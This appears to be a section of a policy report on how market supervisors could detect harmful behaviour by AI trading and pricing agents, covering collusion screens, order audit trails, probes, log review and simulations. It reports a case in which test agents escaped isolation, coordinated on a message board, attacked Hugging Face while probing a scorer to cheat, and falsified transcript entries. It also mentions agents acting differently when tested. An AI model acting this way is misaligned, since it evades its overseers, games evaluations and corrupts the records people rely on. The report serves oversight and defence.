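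Slowing agents down first would be less disruptive than stopping them immediately. Brokers could start by limiting how much each agent may sell in a few minutes, while leaving offers to buy in place. If prices kept falling, they could block all new sales except those that complete a hedge already under way. The last step would be a halt for everybody, which has the advantage over a stop aimed only at agents that nobody has to work out which orders came from them.

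## Whether supervisors can detect harmful behaviour between agents

A trading halt can stop a fall in prices even if no one knows which agents caused it, but a supervisor has to find those agents to punish manipulation or repair a faulty model.

Suppose two agents pass shares in a small company back and forth. One sells 500 shares for $2.00 each through its broker. The other buys them through a different broker and sells them back an hour later for 2% more. After 30 increases the price is about $3.62, and outsiders who think demand is growing start to buy. Each broker sees only a customer making modest trades, mostly at a profit. A supervisor would have to spot the pattern among millions of innocent trades, work out who ran the agents and what those people had told them to do, and act before many outsiders had bought.

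Huang and colleagues call such failures emergent, meaning that they arise from interaction between agents and nobody could predict them from any single agent. According to UNN, ESMA said in 2025 that manipulation by AI bots was a realistic concern but had no statistics suggesting it was already happening. The lack of statistics is weak reassurance, because Goldstein pointed out in the same article that even basic data on the use of AI in trading are missing.

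### Pricing software seen from outside

Screening prices and orders for suspicious patterns is the cheapest method and needs no cooperation from the firms. The best-known example comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their price changes to a public authority. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software, although they didn't know which stations had bought it.

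Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article. For each station, the team found the week of the sharpest change in each of four measures: how often the station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they assumed that the station had adopted pricing software. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available.

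A simple comparison of profit margins could mislead, because a station might buy software when its business is changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's decision from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A head office may subsidise software for the whole brand, and its decision is unlikely to depend on conditions at one station.

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but didn't raise them at stations without a local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted and didn't rise when only some did. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28% for areas with two stations. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase adds about €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

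Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with one of their own, but not more likely to follow an increase. Software that punished price cuts would produce this pattern, but ordinary price matching looks similar. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any of the companies.

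The method depends on a change in behaviour, so it would find nothing in a new market where agents had set the prices from the first day. It also can't show whether neighbouring stations use the same software. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software in the petrol trade.

### Ten thousand pairs of sellers

Even an accurate test for collusion produces many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose an authority tests 10,000 pairs of competing sellers, of which 1% collude, and the test flags 90% of the colluding pairs and 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 90 pairs and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15% of the flagged pairs would be colluding.

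If p is the share of pairs that collude, the share of alarms that are right is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

Most flagged pairs of sellers are actually colluding only if more than about 5% of all pairs collude. An authority can raise the share of flagged pairs that are colluding by testing only sellers it has some other reason to suspect, or by testing the flagged pairs again.

| What the authority does | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
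|---|---|---|---|
| Tests all 10,000 pairs | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Tests only the 1,000 pairs in which both sellers use pricing software, if all 100 colluding pairs are among them | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Tests all pairs, then retests those flagged with an equally accurate, unrelated test | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Does the same, but the second test repeats half of the false alarms | 81 | 248 | 25% |

The second row shows that a census would cut false alarms from 495 to 45 without any improvement in the test. The last row shows a risk when agents run on the same few models. Two innocent sellers whose agents share a model may change their prices at the same time, and every test based on prices will tend to flag them.

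If each alarm took two investigators a month, investigating all the alarms in the first row would take one person about 98 years. A screen is therefore useful for choosing whom to investigate, but an alarm alone does not justify a fine. Firms that know how the screen works can also train their agents to stay just below its threshold.

### Following an order through the market

Records that tie orders to accounts would make the two share-trading agents much easier to catch. The most ambitious system of this kind is the Consolidated Audit Trail in the United States, which covers US shares and the options traded on US exchanges. The SEC required it after investigators took almost five months to publish their findings on the flash crash of 2010.

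Suppose a customer's agent orders 300 shares. Her broker passes the order to a wholesale dealer, which sends an order for 200 to an exchange and later cancels the rest. Each firm reports its own part under its own order number, and the system links the reports under a single code. An investigator can then follow the order from the customer to the exchange, including the cancelled part, which matters because cancelled orders are the main evidence of spoofing.

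The system also gives each customer a code. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that a broker converts the customer's tax number into an interim value, which a separate secure database converts into the code. Someone who uses two brokers should get the same code at both. If one person runs both agents in the example, a search for customers who trade with themselves would find her. It would miss two people working together, but a search for accounts that trade with each other unusually often might catch them. Foreign customers are harder to follow because they may give different identity documents to different brokers and get several codes.

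### The SEC's proposal of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the audit trail, which the exchanges and FINRA run together under Rule 613. A new Rule 17a-26 would replace Rule 613, and exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information to the SEC or an organisation it chooses (SEC, 2026). The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

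The main reasons are cost and governance. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The system has 29 owners, and National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC says this makes it hard to run. Critics have also objected to its collection of investors' personal data. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* notes that Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, proposed abolishing the system.

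The SEC had already ended the reporting of personal data. It dropped tax numbers and dates of birth in 2020, and names, addresses and years of birth for US individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and extended them to foreign customers and companies. The proposed rule would keep these changes. An investigator can still see that certain orders came from the same customer, but has to ask a broker for the customer's name. This adds a step to each investigation but protects millions of people from a single data theft.

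### Looking for the model behind an order

The SEC's concept release describes codes for customers, orders and large traders, but mentions no field for the AI model behind an order. Investigators could still identify some of the accounts that agents use. Robinhood, for example, keeps the money for customers' connected agents in separate accounts, so it could tell the SEC which accounts those are. But it might not know which model a customer had connected.

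The SEC's large-trader rule helps it identify large traders, but would miss large combined sales by small customers whose agents run on the same model. Anyone who controls trades of at least two million shares or $20 million in a day has to register and receives a number, which brokers attach to the trader's records. If 20,000 customers' agents running on one model each sell $1,000 of shares in a day, the sales total $20 million, but none of the customers comes close to the threshold. The model's developer would probably deny that it controls the trades. A similar number for each widely used model would let the SEC add up such sales, though this would depend on the agent identifiers discussed earlier.

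Even with perfect codes, the audit trail would not cover futures, where the heavy selling began in 2010, or purchases from shops and suppliers. The data also arrive late. Firms must report a trade by 8 a.m. the next day, regulators get the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day, and the corrected and linked version follows on the sixth. That is fast enough to investigate fraud, and CNA reports that the SEC has used the data in a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of other people's orders).

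### Test purchases and planted probes

A supervisor without records can gather its own evidence by posing as a customer, as in the test for hidden commissions described earlier. This requires little more than money and accounts, and works best for harm that shows up in individual deals.

Probes can also reveal whether sellers' agents share information. Suppose a test buyer asks two suppliers' agents for a quote on office chairs and tells only the first that she needs them by 14 March. If the second supplier's offer mentions that date, the information has probably leaked. If leaks affect 5% of requests, a tester who sends 59 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. But the probe won't show whether the first agent sent the date to the second or the second read it in a database they share, so investigators would still need the records.

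Clark and Ershov suggest testing suspect pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before firms use them, much as Tran and Yu did with forced price cuts. Such tests would complement investigations of real markets, where a supervisor has much less freedom to experiment. For example, if a supervisor tested agents' reactions by placing share orders it meant to cancel, it would be sending the misleading signals that market abuse law forbids.

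Small probes also can't trigger behaviour that appears only in large events. Buying ten shares doesn't show what 10,000 agents will do when the market falls by 6%. Agents may also behave better if they recognise a test. Fake requests waste honest sellers' time. No supervisor seems to have published results from probes of this kind on AI agents.

### 1,200 agents on one message board

An agent's logs can contain its instructions, the messages it received and the reasoning it wrote down, none of which appear in prices and orders. In the share example, the logs might show whether the two owners asked for the trades or the agents found the scheme themselves. The most thorough published attempt to reconstruct group behaviour from such logs does not concern markets.

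In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a message board. Some 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

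The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they found a division of labour that they would not have seen in any single transcript. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the group.

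The investigation also shows how much can go wrong even when the evidence is good. The first set of transcripts, about 285 selected with search terms, was too narrow. OpenAI later supplied a much broader set, and the investigators substantially revised their account. They estimate that in the end they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones that they had missed.

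METR's investigators couldn't read all the text in their six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and others described malicious acts too charitably. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR noticed no deliberate deception by them but says it couldn't rule it out.

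### Why market logs would be harder to read

A market supervisor would rarely have such easy access to the records. OpenAI had run all the agents itself, so it held nearly all the records and could choose to share them. The two share-trading agents might belong to different customers and run on models from different developers. Each developer would then hold records for only one of the agents and have a duty to protect its customer's privacy.

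Supervisors would also have more to read. Robinhood's agents use tools nearly 30 million times a day, and reading one day's records at 30 seconds each would take about 250,000 hours, so supervisors would depend on AI readers too. They could reduce the risk of shared blind spots by using readers built on other models and having people check a random sample of the results.

Supervisors can also misread logs in good faith. In Tran and Yu's experiments, agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so a search for threatening language would flag the wrong sellers. Agents might also communicate in ways that readers of their messages don't notice. It is therefore safer to use logs to explain a pattern already visible in prices or orders than to search them for suspicious words.

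### Rehearsing a market of agents

Supervisors can also use simulated markets to look for failures before they happen. On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will have language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules.

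Suppose the language-model managers and the rule-based managers receive the same bad news about banks. If 90% of the language-model managers sell bank shares and only half of the rule-based ones do, the researchers can change one condition at a time, such as the wording of the news or a limit on losses, to see what makes the agents act alike. The BIS also plans to study whether agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. It lists the project as ongoing and has not reported results.

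Supervisors can use simulations to identify possible warning signs and to test remedies without risking real money, but a simulation can't detect anything in a real market. The results will also depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble real ones. In the crash experiments discussed earlier, changing the model or an instruction was enough to reverse the outcome, and supervisors don't know what instructions most customers give their agents.

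The Bank of England has faced criticism for moving too slowly on AI. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April the Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee it rejected the charge of a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden's letter, quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, also says the Bank is working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests of the financial sector.

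### Asking firms what they would do

The Bank already runs a different kind of exercise, in which real firms say how they would react to an imaginary shock. Its second system-wide exploratory scenario began in December 2025 and covers private markets, which include loans and company stakes that don't trade on an exchange. In June 2026 participants received a scenario of a severe global recession lasting five years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches the scenario phase of the private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026).

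The exercise has two rounds so that it can capture how the firms affect each other. Suppose 20 funds each plan to survive the shock by borrowing £1 billion. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but the banks they count on would lend only £12 billion in total. In the second round, the funds learn that they are £8 billion short and say what they would sell. Those sales may push down prices for everyone else.

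This format would suit agents well, although the current exercise isn't about them. Firms could run their agents on the scenario instead of asking staff to predict what the agents would do. The firms would have to repeat each run many times, because the same agent may sell in one run and wait in another.

More ambitiously, supervisors could maintain a digital copy of the financial system, keep it up to date with firms' actual holdings, and use it to test shocks at any time. The Bank is taking a small step in that direction by setting up a permanent team of about six to ten people to model how market participants interact under stress, according to the Risk.net article *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses*. Such models usually represent participants as simple sets of rules. To replace these with realistic copies of AI agents, supervisors would need each agent's model,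 instructions and data as well as its holdings, and a copy would go out of date whenever a developer updated the agent's model.

### How late each method is

How long supervisors have to detect harmful behaviour depends on the harm. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, prices began to fall four minutes after a false headline. In METR's case, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one, and the report appeared seven weeks later. Overcharging can last for years.

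| Method | When results arrive | What a supervisor can still limit |
|---|---|---|
| Screen of prices | After weeks or months of data | Overcharging that continues |
| Linked order records | Two to six days after a trade | Repeated manipulation |
| Test purchases | Hours or days, if prepared | Biased choices and leaks that recur |
| Review of logs | Weeks | A second failure of the same kind |
| Simulation | Before the harm | Failures that somebody thought to simulate |

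None of these methods can stop a flash crash. Exchanges watch their own orders as they arrive, and the SEC collects live price and order feeds from many of them, but those feeds don't identify customers or track an order from one firm to the next. Supervisors can identify customers only after a delay, so they still need the automatic stops discussed earlier for fast harms.

An early warning is also of little use if nobody understands it. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy use by agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company investigated, replaced the system on 6 July and approved new tests the next day. OpenAI had removed the old messages, but agents could still use the replacement to communicate, and by the evening of 8 July the new agents had their own message board.

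### Who would hold the data

A customer in Germany might use a US developer's agent to trade on a Singapore exchange through a British broker. Authorities in four countries may then each have a claim to part of the evidence, but none can see all of it.

Securities regulators already help each other with investigations. More than 120 have signed a 2002 agreement, drawn up by their international organisation, IOSCO, that lets them request trading records and the names of account owners from each other. But the agreement was designed for requests about particular suspects, and securities regulators may have no power over an AI developer that isn't a financial firm. EU privacy law also restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries.

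A single worldwide database would be the most powerful solution but probably the least realistic. The US audit trail took 12 years from the SEC's rule to full operation, and its participants are still arguing about who should pay. A global version would need dozens of governments to agree and would be an unusually attractive target for thieves.

Leaving the data where they are and sharing only totals would be easier. If a share's price suddenly fell, a supervisor could ask every large broker how many of those shares agents had sold in the past ten minutes, broken down by model. Suppose three brokers in different countries report sales of 40,000, 35,000 and 50,000 shares by agents running on the same model. No single broker's figure would stand out, but the total of 125,000 might account for most of the fall. The supervisor would then have grounds to ask the model's developer for logs, without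 having seen any customer's name.

Brokers would first have to record the model behind each agent under a common code, which they have no general duty to do. Somebody would also have to check their answers. METR could request data from OpenAI but had no direct access to its systems, and a broker facing a fine would have more reason than OpenAI to leave something out. Regular exercises with invented trades would show which brokers couldn't answer quickly. An answer within an hour would come too late to stop a flash crash, but soon enough to keep a faulty model from trading the next morning.
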